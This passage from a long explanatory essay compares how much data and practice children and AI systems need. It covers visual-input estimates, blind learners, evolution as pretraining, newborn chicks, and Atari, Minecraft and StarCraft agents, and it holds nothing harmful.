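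At three quarters of a word per token, the lower figure is nearly 1.9 billion words. A child hearing speech at the Denver rate would need more than four hundred years to hear that many, and the challenge allows a model to process only a billion, counting repeats. The threshold comes from standard models and may not apply to every design. Charpentier and colleagues consider it an open research problem to get the same mechanisms to form with much less data. Until someone does, the results support Frank's suspicion that the gap is far wider for flexible learning than for grammar.

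## Do children receive more data than models once the senses are counted?

The BabyLM competition's data limit counts only words. A child who hears 10 million words also watches, touches and moves among the things people are talking about, while most BabyLM models receive only text. Some writers argue that a small child has taken in at least as much data as the largest language model once the senses are included.

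### LeCun's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a company that trains models on video. Le (2025) sets out the calculation in *Model Distillation*. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain along an optic nerve with about a million fibres. If each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, two eyes deliver 20 million bytes a second, or about 1,150 terabytes (trillion bytes) in four years.

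LeCun puts the language model's training data at 10 trillion tokens, which he takes to be nearly all the good public text on the internet. At two bytes per token, that is 20 terabytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. The four-year-old's eyes have delivered more than fifty times as much data. LeCun gave the same figures in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

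He gives a lower rate for the optic nerve in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, about a million bytes a second, or one byte per fibre. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a 2026 talk in which he put a four-year-old's vision and all the text on the internet at about 100 terabytes each. The child's total is a tenth of the figure in the earlier version and the text total is five times the earlier one, so the two are now about equal, whereas the child's total was previously fifty times larger.

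### How much does the eye send?

An experiment on guinea pigs supports the lower rate. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from ganglion cells, the cells in the retina whose fibres form the optic nerve. They showed the retinas short films of natural scenes that imitated eye movements and moving objects, and repeated each film 60 to 100 times. They counted the parts of a cell's response that were consistent across showings as signal and the rest as noise.

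The seven types of cell they studied sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average. For the guinea pig's 100,000 or so fibres, the total came to about 875,000 bits a second, or slightly more than one byte (eight bits) per fibre a second. A human optic nerve has ten times as many fibres, so at the same rate it would carry nearly 9 million bits a second, which the researchers compared to an Ethernet connection.

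LeCun's higher rate, ten bytes per fibre each second, comes to 80 million bits a second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that very strong stimulation could push the optic nerve to about 100 million. LeCun's original calculation therefore treats a child's eyes as if they worked near full capacity all day.

Even the lower rate probably overstates what a child receives. Koch and colleagues added up the cells' rates as if their signals were independent, but the signals of neighbouring cells partly overlap. A child's two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds some depth and a slightly wider view but much less new information than the first. At a rounded 10 million bits a second, one eye delivers 72 terabytes in four years and two eyes deliver 144. The useful total is likely to be closer to 72 terabytes, or below it.

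Training sets have grown since LeCun first made his comparison. At his two bytes per token, Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens take 72 terabytes, the same as the input from one eye. Stored at one byte per character, the same text would take about 135 terabytes. A four-year-old's visual input and a recent training set are about the same size, so a small change in the assumptions can make either one larger.

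### Bytes and information

Equal numbers of bytes can hold very different amounts of information. Storing a letter of English text takes eight bits, but English is so predictable that each letter conveys only about one bit, according to the standard estimate that Zheng and Meister use. On that basis, Qwen 3's training text contains about 17 terabytes of information, or less after accounting for repetition between documents. A child's visual input is surely repetitive too, because the same kitchen looks much the same every morning, but there is no equally well-established estimate of how much information each byte of it contains.

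Zheng and Meister measure how much information people can use, rather than how much their senses receive. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, which is 10 bits a second at one bit per letter. The record holder for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so this works out to roughly 12 bits a second. Memorising binary digits gives about 5 bits a second, and reading gives 28 to 45. They take 10 as the typical order of magnitude. The light-sensitive cells in the eye can transmit more than a billion bits a second, so only about one bit in a hundred million affects what the person does.

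| | Raw data (terabytes) | Information content (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Four years of vision at LeCun's higher rate | 1,150 | unknown |
| Four years of vision at LeCun's lower rate, both eyes | 115 | unknown |
| Four years of vision at the rate from Koch and colleagues, both eyes | 144 | unknown, but lower |
| The same, one eye | 72 | unknown, but lower |
| What a person could use in the same hours, at 10 bits a second | | 0.00007 |
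| Llama 3.1's training text | 30 | 7 |
| Qwen 3's training text | 72 | 17 |

The child receives at least as much raw data as either model. But if 10 bits a second is the right measure of what the child receives, Qwen 3 received more than 200,000 times as much as the child.

Zheng and Meister treat the figure as a limit on learning. They calculate that someone who memorised at the highest rate day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They answer the objection that the brain also learns unconsciously from everything it sees by citing an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual brain areas adapted to the stripes, but the kittens had learned only that edges fall within a 40-degree range out of a possible 180, which takes about two bits to specify.

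The kitten example is narrow, since learning what dogs, cups and faces look like must take far more than two bits. A deeper problem is that 10 bits a second measures performance on a task, while learning may draw on much information that never affects the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key harder does not, because the text comes out the same.

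A learner may need far more data than it keeps, as one of Zheng and Meister's own examples shows. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, extracts about 10 bits from each picture by choosing among 1,000 categories, although the picture contains 1.2 million bits. Its developers still had to train it on about a million whole pictures. The 10-bit figure is therefore no reason to dismiss a child's visual experience, but it does show that a byte count is a poor measure of what anyone learned.

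### One number, two conclusions

LeCun uses the visual total to argue that text is not enough. In his view, people learn most of what they know by watching the world and acting on it, and language describes the world only roughly. A system could therefore be trained on everything ever written and still lack the understanding of physical objects that a child or a cat has.

Others use the same kind of total to argue that children are not especially efficient. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* compares a three-year-old with an early Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. To match the model's data, the child would need to take in about 474,000 bits per waking second. At the rate given by Koch and colleagues, two eyes deliver roughly forty times that. Matching Qwen 3 would require about 12 million bits per second, which is more than one eye delivers but less than two do. On this view,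 a child who learns a word from one example already has years of experience with what the word refers to and only has to attach a label to it.

The two arguments give conflicting explanations for the gap. LeCun says that language models get the wrong kind of data, so developers should train on video. The second argument implies that people may have no better method of learning than models do, since they too start with an enormous dataset. Both arguments address the repetition in sensory data. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* points out that internet text is also very repetitive, and LeCun holds that a system needs repetition to learn by predicting missing parts of its input.

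LeCun's own experience counts against the idea that more data would be enough. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his colleagues at Meta had spent about ten years training systems to predict video, and that methods which tried to reconstruct the missing images had essentially failed. A system can't predict the texture of a carpet that the camera has not yet reached, and trying to is a poor way to learn about rooms. He now prefers systems that predict an abstract summary of the scene. If he is right, a machine can receive a lot of visual data and still learn little from it if the training method is unsuitable.

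His interviewer, Lex Fridman, objected that language is already a compressed record of what people have noticed about the world, so a byte of text may teach more than a byte of video. A person reading a book takes in millions of bits a second through the eyes, but only a few dozen bits of text. Many recent models also train on images, and Byrnes argues that anyone who counts a sighted child's visual data should count the model's too.

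### People born blind or deafblind

Byrnes also cites people born blind and people who are both deaf and blind, who he thinks are basically as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. He estimates that more than 99 per cent of sensory data is visual, though he gives the figure from memory and calls the method of calculating it controversial. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* similarly argues that people with so little sensory input could not reason normally if the quantity of input were critical.

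Blind children still receive data through touch, hearing and movement, but how much depends on a very uncertain estimate for touch. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* puts touch at 4 million bits a second, one per receptor in the skin, and hearing at 160,000. The figure for touch is probably too high, since nerves may carry much less than the receptors detect, as they do in the eye. If these figures are right, a blind child receives about a sixth of a sighted child's data, and four years of touch alone come to 29 terabytes, almost as much as Llama 3.1's training text. By Byrnes's estimate, a blind child receives less than a hundredth of a sighted child's data.

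A blind child becomes a generally competent adult without most of the data in LeCun's calculation, which is strong evidence that people don't need those hundred terabytes. It is weaker evidence against LeCun's broader claim that intelligence needs contact with some reality, possibly a simulated one, because a blind child has plenty of contact with the real one. It counts more heavily against the argument that children are not data-poor. If removing most of the input makes little difference to general ability, the size of the input can't explain why human learning looks efficient. Defenders of the argument can point to touch instead, but then they have to accept that a much smaller total is enough.

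Hearing shows that the amount of data a sense supplies is a poor measure of its importance. In the estimate above, it supplies less than 1 per cent of a child's sensory data, but it carries nearly all the language that most children learn from. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* claims that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks while their ability to reason about unfamiliar problems often remains normal. The claim about language is too broad, because deaf children who grow up with a sign language learn it much as hearing children learn speech. A deaf child needs access to language through some channel, but that channel can carry little data.

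Deafblind people are a weaker test case than blind people. Helen Keller, the usual example of success, could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. Neither Byrnes's remark nor the essay's measures how people deafblind from birth develop, so the argument is safest when it relies on blindness alone.

### Training a model on a child's view

Researchers can also test the value of visual experience directly by training a model on some of what a child saw. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes a 2024 experiment by Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University. They used SAYCam, a collection of videos from cameras worn on young children's heads. One boy, Sam, wore the camera on and off from age 6 to 25 months.

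The team took 61 hours of his recordings, about 1 per cent of his waking time over that period, and paired still frames with transcripts of the speech. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers and another did the same for the words. Training adjusted both networks so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment received similar lists. If people often said "ball" while a ball was in view, the lists for the word and the image would gradually become more similar. The recordings were messy, and people often talked about things Sam was not looking at.

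The researchers then gave the model a word and four images from Sam's recordings, and it chose the right image about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The model did almost as well as two others trained on vastly more data, and it recognised many of the same kinds of object in pictures unrelated to Sam's home. The networks had no built-in knowledge specific to word learning, so the result shows that a general method can learn some nouns from a small part of one child's experience.

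It also suggests that this kind of learning requires far less visual data than the four-year total. At the rate from Koch and colleagues, two eyes deliver about half a terabyte in 61 hours, and still frames preserve only part of that. Sam's recordings also kept words together with the sights that accompanied them, which may have made the recordings more useful than the preprocessed images in the BabyLM image track.

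The model still learned only tens of words, while most two-year-olds understand about 300. It did well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room", perhaps because hands and rooms are in view whatever people are talking about. "Hand" and "room" are not the words that children find hardest. The model also learned from transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and from still frames, which don't show how things move. Sam could reach for the ball, or look at his mother to see what she meant, while the model could only process what the camera had recorded. The tests covered only names of physical objects, not the verbs, grammar and abstract ideas that children also begin to learn early.

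## Does evolution count as training data?

The comparisons so far count data only from birth, but natural selection shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years, whereas developers begin pretraining with random parameters. According to this objection, pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together, and a ratio of a model's words to a child's words leaves out most of the human side of the comparison.

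In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) describes an animal's learning during its life as an inner loop, nested in an outer loop of selection across generations. The outer loop works much like reinforcement learning with the number of offspring as the reward, and by his estimate it has involved quadrillions of individual lives. An artificial network has to get from its training data what an animal gets from both loops. Zador therefore suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for training on labelled examples as "supervised learning".

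### What fits in a genome

The usual reply is that the genome is too small to store a trained network. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes one of four forms, or two bits, so the whole genome holds about 0.75 gigabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the contents of an old compact disc. Patel makes the same argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* but puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which is four times too high, so the correct figure strengthens his case.

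A full description of the brain's wiring would be far larger. Zador assumes 100 billion neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection goes would need

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 460 terabytes, or about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection. Even at one bit per connection, storing the brain's connections would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Language models are also too big to fit in the genome. Patel's rough guess for a frontier model is 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take nearly 7,000 times the genome's capacity.

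A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds around 200 million. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. A person, however, can't inherit anything comparable to the parameters of a trained language model. Much of what those parameters encode is also too recent to inherit, since our distant ancestors never encountered traffic lights or computer code.

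### What a short code can specify

The calculation limits how much information evolution could store, but a small amount can have large effects. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to specify a grid of any size. Zador also gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the game's rules. A genome could likewise specify a wiring plan, a learning rule and a set of inborn rewards, such as relief from hunger. Patel accepts this, and thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, while the brain's equivalent of parameters still has to come from experience.

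The length of a code doesn't show how hard it was to find. A six-digit combination contains only about 20 bits, but a thief may have to try a million combinations to open the safe. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* treats each organism's lifetime as one trial in a similar search.

The amount of data evolution used is hard to estimate. If everything that every ancestor saw and heard counts, the total is far larger than any training set. But selection responded only to how many offspring each individual left, so most of what an ancestor experienced had no effect on the genome. Neither the genome's 0.75 gigabytes nor the quadrillions of lives can simply be added to a child's word count.

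Artificial systems show that a long search can produce a fast learner. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) compares ordinary deep learning with networks first trained, in a long outer loop, how to learn. These networks became sample-efficient only within a particular domain, while the ordinary methods were general but inefficient. Zador expects animals to be similarly fast but specialised learners, because selection favours learning quickly what survival requires over being able to learn anything.

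### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill a short code can encode. One network performed a task, and a much smaller one represented the genome. The small network took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and output the strength of the connection between them. It had too few parameters to memorise every connection, so it had to capture regularities in the wiring.

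The team trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to approximate the result, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. They repeated this cycle, then tested the rebuilt network before training it.

| Task | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
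| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either task. On the video game BeamRider, the network rebuilt after 3,500-fold compression played almost as well as a trained one. A short code can therefore encode both a working skill and the means to learn one.

However, starting with a higher score did not make the rebuilt networks learn faster. On the photographs, they improved at the same rate as networks that had reached that score from random parameters. The effect on new tasks varied. A code developed on digits slightly slowed a network's learning of clothing items, while a code developed on photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about twenty passes through the data to one. Copying all the parameters worked equally well, but the code used 92 times fewer numbers.

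Compact codes may also improve learning itself. In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, Tonelli and Mouret (2013) evolved networks whose connections could change with experience. Their results on a simple conditioning task suggested that networks grown from developmental rules could learn better than those whose code listed every connection.

The digit experiment also shows that finding a short code can take more training than learning the skill directly. Shuvaev and colleagues ran 500 cycles with 10,000 images each, or 5 million presentations, to find a code of 1,973 numbers. This was about four times the 1.2 million presentations used in ordinary training of the large network, which took about twenty passes through 60,000 images.

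These experiments still differ greatly from biology. Their strongest compression was a few thousandfold, while Zador's figures imply 600,000-fold compression for a human brain. The method also copies what a network has learned back into its genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge natural selection cannot do.

### What animals can do at birth

Many animals have skills before they could have learned much. Zador points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mouse dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups reared by foster mothers of the other species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. A colt is therefore a poor comparison for a robot that takes millions of steps to learn to walk, because the colt did little of its learning after birth.

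People are unusual in how long they stay immature and how much of that time they spend learning. Even so, inborn and learned abilities work together. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them, but they have to learn which face belongs to whom. Zador thinks inborn circuits may similarly help a child quickly learn the words and grammar of a particular language.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others argue that infants have core knowledge, a small set of inborn systems for understanding things like objects and other agents. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) recounts Spelke's finding that young infants treat things that move together as one object. By five months they also seem to understand that an object is still there when they can't see it. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*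 (2025) cites a 1987 study of the same ability in infants of three and a half months.

Critics reply that such knowledge could come from rapid learning. At ten waking hours a day, a five-month-old has already spent about 1,500 hours looking at the world. Spelke's view and the critics' view both predict that a five-month-old will understand hidden objects, so tests at that age can't easily decide between them. To do so, researchers would have to control everything a baby had seen since birth, which they can't do.

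### Newborn chicks and networks with the same view

A chick walks on its first day and needs no parent, so a laboratory can control its visual experience from the start. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists abilities of chicks raised with a single object, including recognising it from new angles and keeping track of it when it is hidden.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained neural networks on the kind of visual input a newborn chick receives. In the original chick experiment, Justin Wood hatched chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one rotating through 60 degrees. In the second week, one screen showed that object from a new angle and the other showed an unfamiliar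 object. The chicks spent more time near the familiar object for all eleven new angles tested.

The team then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded 80,000 images from a camera moving around inside it. They used the images to train vision transformers, which are image-processing versions of the networks behind language models. These networks have no built-in assumptions about objects or space. Training made a network's descriptions of two images more alike if the images were seen within 300 milliseconds of each other, which works because successive views usually show the same thing. All but the smallest of the main networks matched or beat the chicks at recognising the object from new angles.

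The camera took ten images a second, so the networks had a little over two hours of visual experience, which they went through a hundred times. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn's visual system learns from about 430,000 images in its first day, assuming one image every tenth of a second and half the day asleep. That comes to 3 million in a week. So on this task, a standard network did not need more visual data than an animal.

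But the two tests differed somewhat. In the main test, the researchers added a final layer to each network and trained it on labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks got no labels and had never seen the second object. Without labels, the network still did better than chance, but that is a weaker result than matching the chicks. A chick also chooses where to look, while the networks learned from images in a fixed order. Recognising one object is also only a small part of what a chick can do.

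In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) study visual learning before birth. Before an animal is born or hatches, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina. The team trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated chick retinal waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and the later layers to shapes, and each layer drew on a wider area of the image than the one before. The untrained networks lacked this organisation, which is also found in newborn visual systems.

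The team presents this as evidence that visual structure can develop without genetic instructions. The experiment shows that edge detectors can develop without being specified one by one. But genes build the retina that produces the waves, so an animal may inherit a source of practice data instead of a finished visual system. That would be another way for a short code to prepare a brain for learning, and it would make it harder to separate what an animal inherits from what it learns.

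### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

In autumn 2025 three well-known figures in AI disagreed about what animals imply for language models. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Dwarkesh Patel in September that such models are a dead end. In Patel's summary of Sutton's position, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, language models can't learn on the job, and a system that could would need no special training phase because it would learn as it went, like every animal. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) adds that Sutton wants systems driven by inner motives such as curiosity.

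Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the criticism had merit but doubted that animals learn from scratch. He argued that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution gave it a starting point, whereas a controller with random parameters would only make its muscles twitch. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can give a system a starting point by training it on a vast supply of documents. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote in a post that MarketNews republished. He added that animals hardly ever learn this way, and that reinforcement learning should follow pretraining.

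Patel defended pretraining too, in a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described imitating text as reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts only one token, and argued that this imitation can help a model learn from real results later. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors closer to Sutton's vision. Sutton has since co-founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

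Evolution and pretraining both give later learning a much better start, so Karpathy's comparison works in that respect. It works less well for what they pass on. Zador pointed out in 2019 that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy most or all of its connections, while an animal passes on only what fits in its genome. He suspected that this tighter limit favours general rules that carry over to new situations. If so, pretraining supplies far more knowledge than evolution but perhaps a less adaptable way of learning. Sutton is right that animals learn throughout life, but the zebra example counts against the idea that they need no earlier preparation.

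### Applying the objection to particular skills

The objection is most persuasive for vision and movement, where other animals show how much a newborn can inherit. Comparing how much a toddler practices walking with how much a robot that starts with random parameters does is therefore weak evidence of which has the better learning method.

Inborn constraints on grammar would fit easily into the genome's 0.75 gigabytes, but linguists still disagree about whether children have them. Vocabulary is a better case for comparison, because a child may inherit a tendency to notice what a speaker is looking at but has to learn from other people that a spoon is called a spoon.

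Driving and video games are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them directly. But people bring inherited and learned expectations about objects and movement to both, and they play much worse when experimenters disguise a game's familiar cues. The objection that evolution counts as training data therefore weakens these comparisons but does not invalidate them.

The evolution argument is weakest when the comparison begins after both learners have had their long preparation. Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas even a pretrained model in effect does. Catching up with evolution might explain the trillions of tokens in pretraining, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model needs so much more data afterward.

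If evolution counts as training data for a child, the decades of engineering behind a model should count too. Researchers chose the model's architecture and training settings after many experiments on earlier data, and they based some designs partly on the visual systems of animals. Nobody has totalled the data from evolution or from engineering, so a full ratio of the model's data to the child's can't be calculated.

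Even where the objection makes a comparison unfair, the practical problem may remain. If children learn quickly because they inherit a better learning rule, a developer without that rule still has to supply the extra data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that citing evolution leaves human efficiency unexplained, because whatever makes people efficient still has to be something specific that a genome can encode.

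## How much practice do people and machines need to learn a game or to drive?

It is easier to compare how much practice people and programs need for games than for language, because researchers can count exactly how long each has played. Researchers can also disguise what is on the screen, or build human-like assumptions into a program, to find out how much of the difference comes from prior knowledge.

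### Frostbite

In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping on moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) compares a professional gamer, who practised for about two hours, with DQN, which played for 924 hours, about 460 times as long. DQN also went over each stored frame about eight more times, but it still reached less than 10 per cent of the professional's level.

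Later versions of DQN reached 83 and 96 per cent, but they learned slowly. One scored below 3.5 per cent after two hours, when random play would have earned about 1.5 per cent. It reached 19 per cent after 116 hours and 46 per cent after 231 hours. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then passed the professional's average score within 20 minutes of practice. An informal trial with two people can't establish a human average, but the gap is too wide to depend on who was playing.

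A reviewer objected that DQN started from nothing, while a person comes to Frostbite after years of experience with related problems. The authors agreed and said this was their point, since a machine that learns as people do would also have to bring knowledge to each new task. The Frostbite comparison therefore measures the gap but doesn't show how much of it comes from prior knowledge and how much from a better way of learning.

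### Two hours of Atari

Researchers have since worked on learning Atari games from as little play as the professional had. The usual test, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and allows 100,000 actions in each. An action lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second the limit is about 1.85 hours. The score for each game is

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so random play gets 0 and the human player gets 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, list a mean of 0.44 for SimPLe, an agent from 2019, and 1.95 for the original EfficientZero from 2021. Their own agent, EfficientZero V2, has a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29.

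EfficientZero V2 learns a world model, which predicts how the game will respond to each action. One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third proposes actions, and a fourth estimates how many more points the player is likely to score. Before each move, the agent samples several actions and predicts what would follow each one. It repeatedly drops the less promising half and explores the rest further until one action remains. The agent then uses the game's actual response to correct the world model, and the result of the search to train the network that proposes actions.

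The agent also learns more from old experience. It plays badly early in training, so the points it earned from a position then understate what that position is worth to a better player. The agent searches forward from the old position again with its current model and skill, and learns from the new estimate.

Byrnes doubts that replacing real practice with imagined practice makes a machine's learning more comparable to a person's. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, trained on 40 million games against itself, and he would still consider that number important if nearly all of the games had taken place inside a learned model. A person who plays chess in their head mostly stops taking in the outside world, so imagined practice takes time away from real experience. A developer with plenty of compute and little data can ignore this objection. It matters more for explaining why people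 learn quickly, because an agent can match a person's two hours of play only by doing a great deal of extra practice that isn't counted in the two hours.

The averages also hide large differences between games.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 2 | 31 | 400 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 |
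| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 30 | 0 |

EfficientZero V2 beat the human on 15 of the 26 games, but Breakout and Demon Attack contribute more than a third of its mean score. In Frostbite it got a quarter of the way from random play to the human score, which is still poor, though much better than DQN's successors managed in two hours. On nine games, including the last five in the table, the human beat every agent that Wang and colleagues list. The agents do best in games where points come quickly and reactions matter, and worst in games where a player has to explore or plan for a long time before scoring, such as Private Eye, in which a detective searches a city for clues.

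The choice of games also favours the agents. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) notes that the 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) points out that all of them are deterministic. The same moves therefore always have the same result, and an agent can partly rely on memorised sequences.

Progress on this test seems to have slowed. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the best agent. Two agents from 2026 have lower means, 1.10 in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), which uses a single model for all the games, and 0.93 in *NASDAQ* (2026). BBF is a strong agent from 2023 that has no world model to plan in. Feigenbaum and colleagues raised its average over the middle half of results from 0.84 to 0.96 by averaging the estimates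 of five networks, which took eight times the compute. A single network of about the same total size scored only 0.72, so making the network bigger did not help by itself.

### Minecraft and StarCraft

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes a long chain of tasks, from gathering wood to making an iron pickaxe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first agent to learn to do this from scratch, without recordings of human play or a specially arranged curriculum. It needed up to 100 million steps in the game.

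Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the video, then the players' actions and rewards, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own predictions. This kind of training is attractive for robots, which can do damage while they are learning.

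In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 per cent of the time. Experienced players find a diamond in about 20 minutes, but that excludes the time they spent learning, so dividing Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours of training data by 20 minutes would not give a ratio of sample efficiency. Dreamer 4 outperformed VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recordings, with a hundredth of the data.

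Dreamer 4 learned most of how Minecraft works from watching recordings of people playing. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of the recordings, the model gained 85 or 100 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of picture accuracy. This somewhat supports the idea that a learner with a good model of the world needs little further practice to learn what its own actions do. However, the recordings also contained a great deal of skilled human play, which a person exploring Minecraft alone would not see.

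AlphaStar used far more play to learn StarCraft II. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Then it spent 44 days playing against versions of itself. DeepMind did not report the game time for this stage directly, but its training speed gives an estimate. Twelve learners each processed about 50,000 moves a second and used each move twice, so about 25,000 were new. With 0.369 seconds of game time per move, the total is

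12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 days ≈ 4.9 million days, or 13,300 years

If the 50,000 were all new moves, the estimate of 13,300 years would double. Shared equally, 13,300 years is about 1,100 years for each learner. A person who practised for 10,000 hours would have played for the equivalent of a little over one year without a break, about a thousandth of one learner's share. But DeepMind could run the game cheaply and had little reason to limit AlphaStar's practice, so AlphaStar may have needed far less than the 13,300 years it used.

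### Taking away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people depend on prior knowledge. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and opens a door, and they told players nothing about the goal. They then changed the game's appearance while keeping its layout and rules the same, and gave each version to 120 new players.

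| Change to the game's appearance | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, spikes and enemies | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
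| All these kinds of object cue hidden together | 20 | 40 |

With everything hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The assumptions that mattered most were general ones, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing that keys open doors mattered less.

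The comparison with machines covers only a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time. On the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones. A reinforcement learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million in both cases. Disguising the pictures cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

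The remaining advantage may still come from prior knowledge. Even in the hardest version of the full game, players knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that a game has a goal. In a separate test that reversed the arrow keys, completion time rose to about 3 minutes. The experiment is good evidence that priors matter a great deal, but it can't show that people and machines would learn equally fast without them, because nobody can remove all of a person's priors.

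Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found hidden rewards on the way and earned almost four times as much.

### Giving machines what people know

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, took the opposite approach by building human-like assumptions into an agent called EMPA. It assumes that the world contains objects of different kinds, that some of them pursue goals, and that events happen when objects touch. It writes possible rules for the game as short programs and keeps the ones that best explain what it has seen. To learn more, it brings together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch. Then it plans with the most probable rules.

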